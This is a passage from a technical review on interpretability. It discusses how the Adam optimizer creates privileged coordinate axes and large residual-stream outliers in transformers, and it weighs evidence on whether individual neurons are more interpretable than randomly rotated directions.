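| Step in the rotated coordinates | (−0.14, −0.28) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Second step, rotated back | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.14, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems. Adam changes both of the original weights when it runs in the original coordinates, but only the first of them when it runs in the rotated coordinates.

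Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes because Adam squares each entry of the gradient. Rotating (3, 1) by 45 degrees and then squaring each entry gives (2, 8), while squaring first and then rotating gives about (5.7, 7.1). Reordering entries or flipping their signs causes no such conflict, because squaring removes signs and acts on every entry alike. Adam therefore treats networks alike if they differ only by a signed permutation, which is a combination of reordering and sign flips.

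Training usually starts from independent normal random weights, so a rotated start is as likely as the original. If the architecture also allows the rotation, gradient descent can't favour any direction on average over many runs. Under Adam, the coordinate axes as a group can differ from all other directions, though coordinate 7 is no more likely to stand out than coordinate 12.

### Large coordinates in the residual stream

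Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in the test texts. The model's computation may well require a long vector in some direction, but if that direction were random, each coordinate would have only about 3% of the vector's length.

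To measure this without a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of each token's activation vector: subtract the mean entry from every entry, then divide the average fourth power of the results by their squared variance. This kurtosis is taken across all the coordinates on one input, whereas independent component analysis uses the kurtosis of one coordinate across many inputs. If features lie in random directions, the entries of an activation vector look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 999 standard normal entries and one entry of 100 has a kurtosis above 800.

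The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and randomly rotating the activations brought it almost exactly to 3. A high value is evidence of special axes, but a value of 3 doesn't rule them out, since features aligned with the axes could have normally distributed values.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. LayerNorm treats coordinates differently, so they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates. The model trained equally well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

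Another possible cause was rounding error, which depends on how numbers of different sizes combine in each coordinate. Rotating the trained model had hardly changed its loss, but that tested only the forward computation. The researchers therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each place. Both learned as well as the original, which is hard to explain if the axes help with rounding.

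In both models, the stream itself had a kurtosis near 3. But in the model with a single shared rotation, the coordinates in which the layers computed had tails as heavy as the original model's. In the model with a different rotation at each point, these tails almost disappeared. Large coordinates therefore seem to arise only when many layers share the same axes.

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by elimination, but they called this conclusion provisional and had not trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model to write children's stories, both with and without Adam. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with gradient descent and momentum, even though both versions reached the same loss.

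This is strong evidence that the choice of optimizer matters, but gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam and differs from it in more than its treatment of axes.

### Which optimizers respect rotations?

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general test. It applies to models that use two matrices only through their product UVᵀ, as an attention head uses its query and key weights. Rotating both, to UQ and VQ, changes no output. It turns the gradient G of either matrix into GQ, so an optimizer that respects the rotation must turn its update Φ(G) into Φ(G)Q. For updates that use only the current gradient, this happens for every rotation exactly when

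Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. It is easy to see that updates of this form pass. Replacing G with GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity, and the last factor supplies the Q. The converse comes from an earlier theorem by Villar and colleagues.

For gradient descent, H is a constant. Muon, a newer optimizer, takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient (with momentum) and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Without momentum, and if the inverse exists, its update is (GGᵀ)^(−½)G, which has the required form. No nonlinear function applied separately to each entry has this form. This rules out Adam, which on the first step applies something close to the sign function to each entry.

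Optimizers that use past gradients need a separate analysis. Of these, gradient descent with momentum, Muon and Shampoo don't pick out coordinate axes. Neither does a variant of Adam that Singh calls scalar-Adam, which divides all entries of the update by one shared average gradient size. Adam itself does, as do RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor. Adding ordinary weight decay doesn't change which optimizers pick out axes, because rotating the weights leaves their squared norm the same.

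Singh then used nine optimizers to reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from random measurements. The measurements did not determine the matrix, so an optimizer could fit them perfectly and still return the wrong one. At each method's best learning rate, every run of the four methods that respect rotations had a relative error of at most 0.313, while every run of the other five had an error of at least 0.337. Adam's error averaged 0.570 and scalar-Adam's averaged 0.201.

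Adam's dependence on axes accounts for only about 30% of the gap in error between 0.570 and 0.201. Singh tested a version of Adam that shares one gradient average within each row of U or V but lets rows differ. A rotation Q mixes entries only within rows, so this version doesn't depend on the axes, but it keeps some of Adam's unequal step sizes. Its error was 0.461. Removing the remaining differences in step size closed the rest of the gap.

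Respecting rotations also doesn't guarantee a good solution. Another method that passes Singh's test had an error of 0.61, which is worse than Adam's. Signum fails the test but recovered the matrix almost perfectly when the training schedule was long enough.

Adam and gradient descent reach different solutions even when the steps are small. On four datasets of satellite and aerial images, Singh lowered the step size more than a thousandfold and compared solutions with equal training loss. The distance between Adam's solutions and gradient descent's remained hundreds to thousands of times larger than the distance between two gradient-descent solutions with different step sizes.

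Gradient descent also limits the freedom in factored models. In the limit of small steps, it conserves UᵀU − VᵀV. If both matrices start near zero, this difference stays near zero, so the factors remain almost balanced. Like the penalty on squared entries, this leaves little freedom beyond rotations. Attention heads start from larger weights, so their factors aren't guaranteed to be balanced.

### Twins that start as the same function

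To test for axis dependence in a transformer, Singh trained pairs of networks that began with identical outputs. Singh applied a random rotation to the queries and keys of every attention head in one network of each pair, then trained both on the same data in the same order. For comparison, Singh also trained pairs that initially differed only by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷, to measure how much tiny numerical differences grow during training.

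The networks had two layers and learned to add numbers modulo 47. Under Adam, the rotated twins' output scores differed on the first step by roughly 10,000 times as much as the perturbed twins' did. At the end of training, the rotated twins' query-key products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56% of the product's size. This product doesn't depend on a head's internal coordinates, so the twins had learned different ways of scoring tokens.

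Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close together as the perturbed ones. Muon's rotated twins drifted apart later in training, but its perturbed twins drifted by the same amount, so the likely cause is growing rounding error rather than the rotation.

The separation can make it harder to merge models. On character-level text, Singh found the best rotation to align Adam-trained twins, then averaged their weights. The merged model's loss was 0.052 nats higher than the twins' average. Merging did not raise the loss for optimizers whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. It also didn't raise the loss when Adam-trained twins had shared a short initial period of training, or when both had started from the published GPT-2 small weights, so most fine-tuned copies of one model should avoid this problem.

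LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix, and these two matrices have the same rotational freedom. When trained with Adam, the LoRA twins also separated on the first update, though their final losses stayed close.

All these experiments are small. The largest twins that Singh trained to convergence had six layers and a width of 256, though he also confirmed the separation at a width of 768, the same as GPT-2 small. The difference on the first step follows from an exact formula and doesn't depend on scale, but the 56% and 0.052-nat figures could be quite different in a large model. Most current models also use RoPE, which allows only a scaled rotation within each pair of query-key coordinates. Adam's steps depend on those rotations too, since the example with g = (3, 1) was a rotation of one pair.

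### Do the axes help training?

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues ran Adam in rotated coordinates. They rotated the gradient before passing it to Adam, then rotated the resulting update back. Rotating all the parameters together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%. It hardly affected ResNet-50, for which Adam has little advantage.

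Their explanation is that after a random rotation, the average squared gradients are more alike across coordinates, so Adam adapts its step sizes less. But the usual axes aren't the best ones. GPT-2 trained faster when they rotated each layer's gradient to align with its singular directions, recomputing those directions every 200 steps.

Rotating all parameters slowed training, but Elhage and colleagues found no slowdown when they rotated only the residual stream. These results are compatible because rotating all parameters mixes weights from different layers, which no change of activation coordinates can do. Training also did not slow significantly when Maes and colleagues mixed only weights that feed the same output neuron.

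Researchers can also add a preferred direction to the architecture. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) added random vectors to the queries and values of every attention head. They drew new vectors for each batch instead of training them, and gave the ones added to the queries a nonzero mean, which singled out one direction in each head.

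In 124-million-parameter models, this lowered the best loss from 3.84 to 3.67 for gradient descent with momentum, and from 3.93 to 3.35 for an energy-conserving optimizer. With AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, the loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. AdamW may already pick out axes of its own, which would explain this pattern, but each figure is the better of only two runs. With a different activation function, the energy-conserving optimizer's improvement shrank to about 0.03.

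The models also used the new direction. A key that points along the mean query vector gets more attention from every token. In one head, the keys most aligned with it belonged to words that often open sentences, such as "Considering" and "Given", and the least aligned belonged to word fragments such as "oll". Across heads, the mean cosine for the most aligned tokens was 0.73, compared with 0.49 in models without the added vectors. An arbitrary direction can therefore acquire meaning if the architecture lets the network use it.

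### Training without large coordinates

If Adam's axes cause the large coordinates, running Adam in other axes should remove them. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, an optimizer that does this using a fixed random rotation for each set of parameters. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, 5 with gradient descent and momentum, and 3 with OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam reached almost the same loss as Adam in the same number of steps, so slow training can't explain the drop.

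However, OrthoAdam required changing the architecture to use a single normalization gain instead of one per coordinate, and a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little attention to every token. An ordinary softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, and when no token is useful to a head, it often puts that weight on the first token. With OrthoAdam but an ordinary softmax, kurtosis in a longer-trained GPT-2 fell only from 515 to 446 on the first token, but from 142 to 20 on later tokens. In a model with Llama's architecture, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference.

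In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed large coordinates without changing the softmax. They used Muon for the hidden layers and kept Adam for the embeddings, where Muon would have slowed training by another 6%. To keep Adam's axes in the embeddings from carrying over to the rest of the model, they added a trainable matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. The table gives the excess kurtosis of 1.4-billion-parameter models after 100 billion tokens.

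| Hidden layers | Embeddings | Normalization gains | Added matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon | Muon | One per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon | Adam | One in total | No | 67 |
| Muon | Adam | One in total | Yes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam only in the hidden layers made little difference. Even with Muon everywhere, the normalization gains could still favour the coordinate axes, because each gain is updated separately during training, though neighbouring weights can absorb the gains afterwards.

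The full combination scored about the same as Adam on average across ten benchmarks (41.4 against 41.5) and much higher after rounding to 4 bits (37.5 against 26.8). Park, Lee and colleagues also trained a model this way on a trillion tokens, and no large coordinates appeared. Its attention heads still concentrated on particular tokens, so this concentration doesn't by itself produce large coordinates. It is unclear why OrthoAdam needed a different softmax and this method did not.

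These details matter because Adam is no longer universal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. But developers who use optimizers like Muon commonly keep Adam-style updates for the embeddings and the output layer, as Gong and colleagues note. A model trained with Muon could therefore still have preferred axes in its residual stream.

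### What a large coordinate does to cosines

Suppose two tokens have 1,000-dimensional activation vectors. Both vectors have the value 100 in the same coordinate, and their other 999 entries are independent standard normal numbers. The shared coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product, and each vector has a squared length of about 11,000, so the cosine similarity is about 0.91. Without that coordinate, it would be close to 0. A researcher who saw only the 0.91 might conclude that the model represents the two tokens in nearly the same way.

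Rotating the activations doesn't fix the misleading cosine. A suitable rotation spreads the large value evenly over all coordinates and lowers the kurtosis to 3, because kurtosis measures how a vector's length is distributed over the axes. The cosine stays at 0.91 because the two vectors still share a long component, even though it points in a new direction. A model can therefore have misleading cosines without any unusually large coordinates.

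Subtracting the average activation over many tokens removes the shared component if that component is constant. This works equally well after a rotation, whereas deleting the largest coordinate works only in the original axes. But if the largest coordinate is 100 on half of the tokens and 50 on the rest, subtraction leaves values of 25 and −25. Two otherwise unrelated tokens then have a cosine of about 0.38 if their values match and −0.38 if they differ. One coordinate still determines the cosine, and it may not represent anything of interest.

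### Large coordinates without a concept

Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and hypothesized that they are an artefact of the optimizer and represent no feature of the text. A coordinate with the same value on every token can't distinguish one text from another, but small variations around a large average could still carry information. *S2D* (2026) argues that the directions a weight matrix amplifies most are meaningful, but that their extreme strength is mostly an artefact of training.

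A coordinate can also have a function without representing a concept. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that large values work with normalization to rescale the rest of the vector. In the example with one entry of 100, RMSNorm divides every entry by about 3.3. Without the large entry, it would divide by about 1, so a model can shrink all the other coordinates by making one coordinate larger. When the researchers gave a model with 24 billion parameters a separate gate for rescaling, its activations stayed small throughout training. Deleting a large coordinate from an ordinary model might therefore do a lot of damage by changing the scale of all the others, even if that coordinate carried no information about the text.

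Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the large coordinates. This would be weak evidence that those coordinates represent anything, because an autoencoder has to reproduce large values to keep its error low, even if they are meaningless. The evidence would be more convincing if a coordinate's value changed with a particular concept across texts, and if changing that value affected the model's use of the concept by more than the change in scale could explain.

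## Whether neurons are more interpretable than rotated directions

Activation functions and Adam both treat a layer's coordinate axes differently from other directions. But an axis can stand out without representing a concept, as the large coordinates in the residual stream do. Anyone who interprets single neurons therefore needs evidence that neurons are easier to understand than other directions in the same layer.

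The most direct test scores every neuron in a single trained network, using a measure of interpretability that works for any direction. It then multiplies each activation vector h by a random orthogonal matrix Q and scores each coordinate of Qh in the same way, on the same inputs. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. Rotation preserves the information in the vectors, their lengths and the angles between them, so if the neurons score clearly higher, the reason must be their axes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes a suitable measure for image networks, which is automated but grounded in human judgements and applies to both neurons and directions that an algorithm finds.

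### Why a high score needs a comparison

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Its activations are near (2, 0) for texts about cooking, (−1, 1.7) for texts about tax, and (−1, −1.7) for texts about football. The table gives each topic's typical values on the two neuron axes and on the same axes rotated by 45 degrees.

| | Cooking | Tax | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axis 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Original axis 2 | 0 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
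| Rotated axis 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| Rotated axis 2 | −1.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

On every axis, the texts with the highest values share a topic. Someone who labels axes by their top examples would label both the original and the rotated axes "cooking" and "tax", with equal confidence. The difference appears only at lower values. If an axis counts as active above 0.3, each original axis is active for one topic, while the first rotated axis is active for both.

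*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports on sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models of many sizes, including models with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models got automated interpretability scores similar to those from the trained ones. A high average score is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with the score for a random network or a random set of axes.

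### Early tests on image networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the handwritten digits that most activated each unit of a trained network, then for those whose activations lay furthest along random directions. In both cases, the digits in each set shared a feature. One random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and another those with a round stroke at the top. They concluded that individual units seemed no better than random directions for studying what the network represents.

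Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They used photographs in which people had marked the regions showing each object, texture or other concept. For each unit, they found the image regions where it was most active and compared them with the regions marked for each concept, dividing the area the two sets share by the total area they cover. A unit with enough overlap counts as a detector for that concept, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

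They applied this to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused losses that grew with the amount of rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer study, found large drops in two versions of AlexNet, one trained to recognize scenes and the other objects. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched the concept better than the best axis of the rotated layer.

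The two measures can disagree about the same layer, as the table of topics shows. Every axis seems to have a clear meaning when only its top examples are considered, but measuring overlap over a wider range of activations shows that the first rotated axis mixes two topics. If the topics are equally common, its overlap with cooking is one half, whereas the original axis had an overlap of 1. Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a common property after seeing the images, while Bau and colleagues fixed their list of concepts in advance. A fixed list misses any concept that isn't on it, but it makes it harder to read a shared meaning into an arbitrary set of images. The two studies also used different networks and images, so the measures may not explain the whole disagreement.

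Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the activation function is responsible by repeating the rotation test on image networks with and without an activation function at the point of measurement. Without one, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units in a modified ResNet-50, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt. Those layers had far fewer detectors in any basis, so rotation had fewer to remove. Still, the result fits the earlier theory that an activation function distinguishes a neuron's axis from its rotations.

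Even if neurons are more interpretable than random axes, some other set of axes could be more interpretable than both. Principal components, like random axes, are a rotation of the neurons, but the data determine them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) finds that in AlexNet, explanations based on principal components are easier to understand than explanations based on neurons, and reflect more of what the network does. This is compatible with the 80% drop, since a random rotation is very unlikely to be close to the principal components.

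### When features outnumber neurons

In the example with two neurons and three topics, no rotation can give every topic its own axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer of n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more than n features if their directions are nearly perpendicular. This arrangement, called superposition, works when few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference. A neuron in such a layer takes part in several features, and so does any rotated coordinate.

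A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts, without superposition, because a rotation can mix two features even when each could have its own neuron. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction and reserves "superposition" for layers that linearly represent more features than they have dimensions. If a layer is only rotated, the right rotation gives each feature its own axis, but a layer with superposition needs more directions than it has neurons, which is the usual reason for training sparse autoencoders.

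In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and several of the same colleagues tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax weight. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons shrinks.

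The SoLU activation function raised the share of neurons with a readily understandable meaning from 35% to 60%, as judged by people who did not know which model each neuron came from. However, the models needed an extra normalization step after SoLU to perform well, and that step can enlarge small activations again. Other features may therefore have remained as small activations spread across many neurons, where they would be even harder to find. The result shows that the choice of activation function affects how readable neurons are, but it does not compare neurons with rotated axes in the same model.

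Other attempts to interpret neurons in language models had poor results. Cammarata (2026) notes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in an influential 2023 study of a small language model. In the same year, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Several studies in 2026 had much more favourable results.

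### How few neurons a computation needs

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP blocks. In each block, one or more matrices map the residual stream to the neurons' inputs, an activation function produces their activations, and another matrix maps these back to the stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject.

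Researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb and kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit. They replaced the activations of all the remaining neurons with their averages and measured how much of the preference survived. Then they averaged the circuit's activations instead, to check that the preference disappeared. With the best ranking method, a circuit of about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference on held-out sentences, and averaging those neurons removed almost all of it. This made neurons as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

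Earlier work had found neurons much less sparse, partly because it used the coordinates of the block's output instead of the neurons. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they switched from outputs to neurons. They suggest this is because an activation function acts on each neuron, while no such function acts on the output coordinates. This comparison is close to a test of whether the choice of axes matters, but the output matrix also compresses the activations, from 14,336 neurons to 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the difference could come from compression. Searching for circuits in rotated neuron activations would separate the effect of the axes from the effect of compression.

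*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, measured the sparsity of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on general text. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

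A random rotation of any fixed vector gives coordinates that look like draws from a normal distribution. The largest 7.8% of these coordinates by absolute value account for about 38% of the vector's squared length, so keeping only those would discard the other 62%. Keeping the same fraction of neurons could preserve far more if their activations are concentrated in a few large values. But removing much of the activation vector's squared length might raise the model's loss only slightly. To test how well rotated axes do, one would have to rotate each expert's activations, delete the weakest 92.2% of the new coordinates, rotate back, and measure the loss.

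The 2.9% figure also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
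| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose, to 286,000. Whether this counts as sparse depends on the purpose. The share is the relevant figure for identifying which neurons matter on a given token, but 286,000 neurons is a lot for someone who hopes to read through everything that contributed to a prediction, even if each has a clear meaning.

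The favourable result also depends partly on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left intact the shared expert, a block that processes every token. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons responded to unusually few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them. Grouping those tokens with a standard clustering method instead gave almost the same selectivity. Much of the neurons' apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.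 A rotation within each expert would control for this sorting, because the original and rotated axes would receive the same tokens.

### What individual neurons contribute

A neuron can be sparse without being understandable. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting the poles separately is sensible for gated units, whose activations can be positive or negative, but it doubles the number of units available for concepts. In the three-topic example, one pole of the second original axis represents tax and the other represents football.

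The percentages depend on how far the auditor looks into weak activations and on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The training history connects the first and last, which look unrelated as text. Cammarata calls this growth into neighbouring meanings recursive generalization and argues that researchers often mistook it for superposition. The explanation is plausible for such cases, though one could link almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps. Applying the same rule to rotated axes would show how permissive it is.

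Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by its connections as well as by the text that activates it. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group similar cases into modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing strong activations with values simulated from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

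Their analysis of computational roles includes random-direction baselines, so it also tests the choice of axes. The comparison is fair only if the random directions go through the same steps as the neurons. A weighted sum of thousands of neurons tends to have fewer extreme values than a single neuron, so selecting examples above a fixed activation would favour the neurons, while selecting the same top percentage for both would not. Separate random directions can't serve as a control for the 92.2% result, because deleting the weakest coordinates requires a complete set of axes.

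The headline scores for descriptions cover only neurons. Detection against random text is an easy test, and the rotated axes in the three-topic example could pass it, because their top texts also share a topic. Simulation is harder, because the description has to predict how active the neuron is on each token and the model has to be able to use the prediction. But without a score for rotated axes, we can't tell how much of the 73% depends on choosing neurons over rotated axes.

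In work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) studied what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds the same output vector, multiplied by its activation. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

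Having a fixed output vector doesn't distinguish neurons from rotated coordinates. If the output matrix is W, the block's output is

Wh = (WQᵀ)(Qh)

so each rotated coordinate also adds a fixed vector, a column of WQᵀ, multiplied by its value. Each of these columns is a mixture of all the neurons' output vectors. One would expect such mixtures to be harder to read, but the 1% figure doesn't measure this, and a rotated control would. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their meaning were mostly better at spotting harmful text than searches by keyword or similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually beat them. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. This makes neurons useful, but it's not evidence that no other axes would have worked as well.

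### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies directions learned by a second network, called a transcoder. The transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP block using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. The training does not require these directions to match those of any neuron.

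In 13 published transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a distinct group of units whose reading and writing directions each had a cosine of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding direction of a single neuron. Random directions in a few thousand dimensions have cosines of around 0.02, so chance cannot explain the match. The residual stream's arbitrary coordinates cannot explain it either, since rotating the stream leaves the cosines unchanged. These "neuron features" accounted for 57.9% of all transcoder activations in the late layers of Gemma 3 1B and 82.8% in those of Gemma 3 27B.

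Neuron features were also more stable across training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 units, 9,800 had a close match in a transcoder trained from another seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. But with a million units, 22,000 had a match, and only 10,500 of those were neuron features. Larger transcoders evidently find other reproducible directions too, so the paper's statement that only neuron features recur is too strong.

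This is better evidence about axes than a high score for neurons is, because the transcoder could have learned mixtures of neurons and often didn't. It applies mainly to the later half of the network, since early layers had almost no neuron features. It is also stronger evidence about how the block computes than about what its neurons mean. When a block's output is a sum of its neurons' contributions, units that resemble those neurons can imitate it most easily, even if every neuron responds to a meaningless mixture.

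Shabalin and Piotrowski found mixed results on meaning when they tested whether a judge could match text examples to the unit that produced them. With examples from the top of each unit's activation range, neurons did about as well as transcoder units. With examples from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse, and the researchers could often divide a neuron's examples into several coherent groups. Early work on image networks similarly found that neurons look easier to interpret at the top of their range than across all of it.

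Neurons also missed very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder unit and the neuron that best indicated it. The example that activated the transcoder unit most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's almost never did. Yet the selected neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.988 for detecting the phrases, so a neuron can score well at detecting a phrase without being dedicated to it. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it is a mixture-of-experts model, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

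### Do concepts still share neurons?

The superposition argument predicts that neurons must mix features if a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and describe each neuron's activation as contributing to several features in a way that depends on the context. The neuron that promotes "John" fits both this description and Shone and Dunlap's finding, because it never has to contribute to both facts at once. Rare overlap on a single input therefore doesn't rule out superposition, which works best when the features that share neurons seldom occur together.

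Cammarata disputes the evidence that led many researchers to accept superposition. The best-known example was an image network in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons, from which later layers could supposedly recover it. Cammarata found no later neuron that reads that combination. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. This is a good argument that something other than superposition made those neurons hard to interpret, though it doesn't show what happens in other networks.

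In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained transformers that use most of their capacity have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that compression is more necessary in the stream, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more capacity than the superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a decomposition of a language model's weights that found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than neurons. Unlike most audits of single neurons, this count bears on whether features outnumber neurons, though its reliability depends on how the method divides the weights into components.

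The choice of texts can affect all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the Goodfire descriptions on nonsense, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Two features that rarely occur together in ordinary text might well occur together in these texts, and a neuron that seemed to respond to one feature could turn out to respond to both.

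### Which studies test the axes

| Source | Comparison | Bears on the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Top images for units and for random directions | Yes, at the highest activations |
| Bau and colleagues | Concept detectors before and after rotation | Yes |
| Godfrey and colleagues | Rotation with and without an activation function | Yes, and on why they matter |
| *Softmax Linear Units* | Neurons under two activation functions | No, only legibility |
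| Arora and colleagues | Neurons, block outputs and autoencoder features | Indirectly |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons and freely learned directions | Indirectly |
| Tigges and colleagues | Sparsity, roles and descriptions of neurons | Through the random-direction baselines; the headline figures measure sparsity and legibility |
| Cammarata | Audit of neurons' jobs | No, only legibility |
| Shone and Dunlap | Audit of neurons' contributions | No, only legibility |
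| inneratom-ai | Neurons needed in 23 models | No, only sparsity |

A language-model version of the 2017 experiment would give an agent examples from neurons and from rotated coordinates without telling it which were which. The examples should come from the middle of each unit's activation range as well as the top, and the agent's descriptions should be tested on how well they predict activations on new texts, including unusual ones. If the descriptions worked as well for rotated coordinates as for neurons, they would reflect how texts cluster in the layer rather than anything special about neurons. If they worked better for neurons, neurons would still need to be compared with principal components and learned dictionaries before anyone could call them the best units available.

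## Measuring which freedom separates two trained networks

Even if one network's neurons are easier to interpret than rotated axes, a second training run could produce quite different neurons. To measure how much two networks share, researchers run both on the same inputs and look for the simplest map from one network's activations to the other's.

### Aligning the same pair three times

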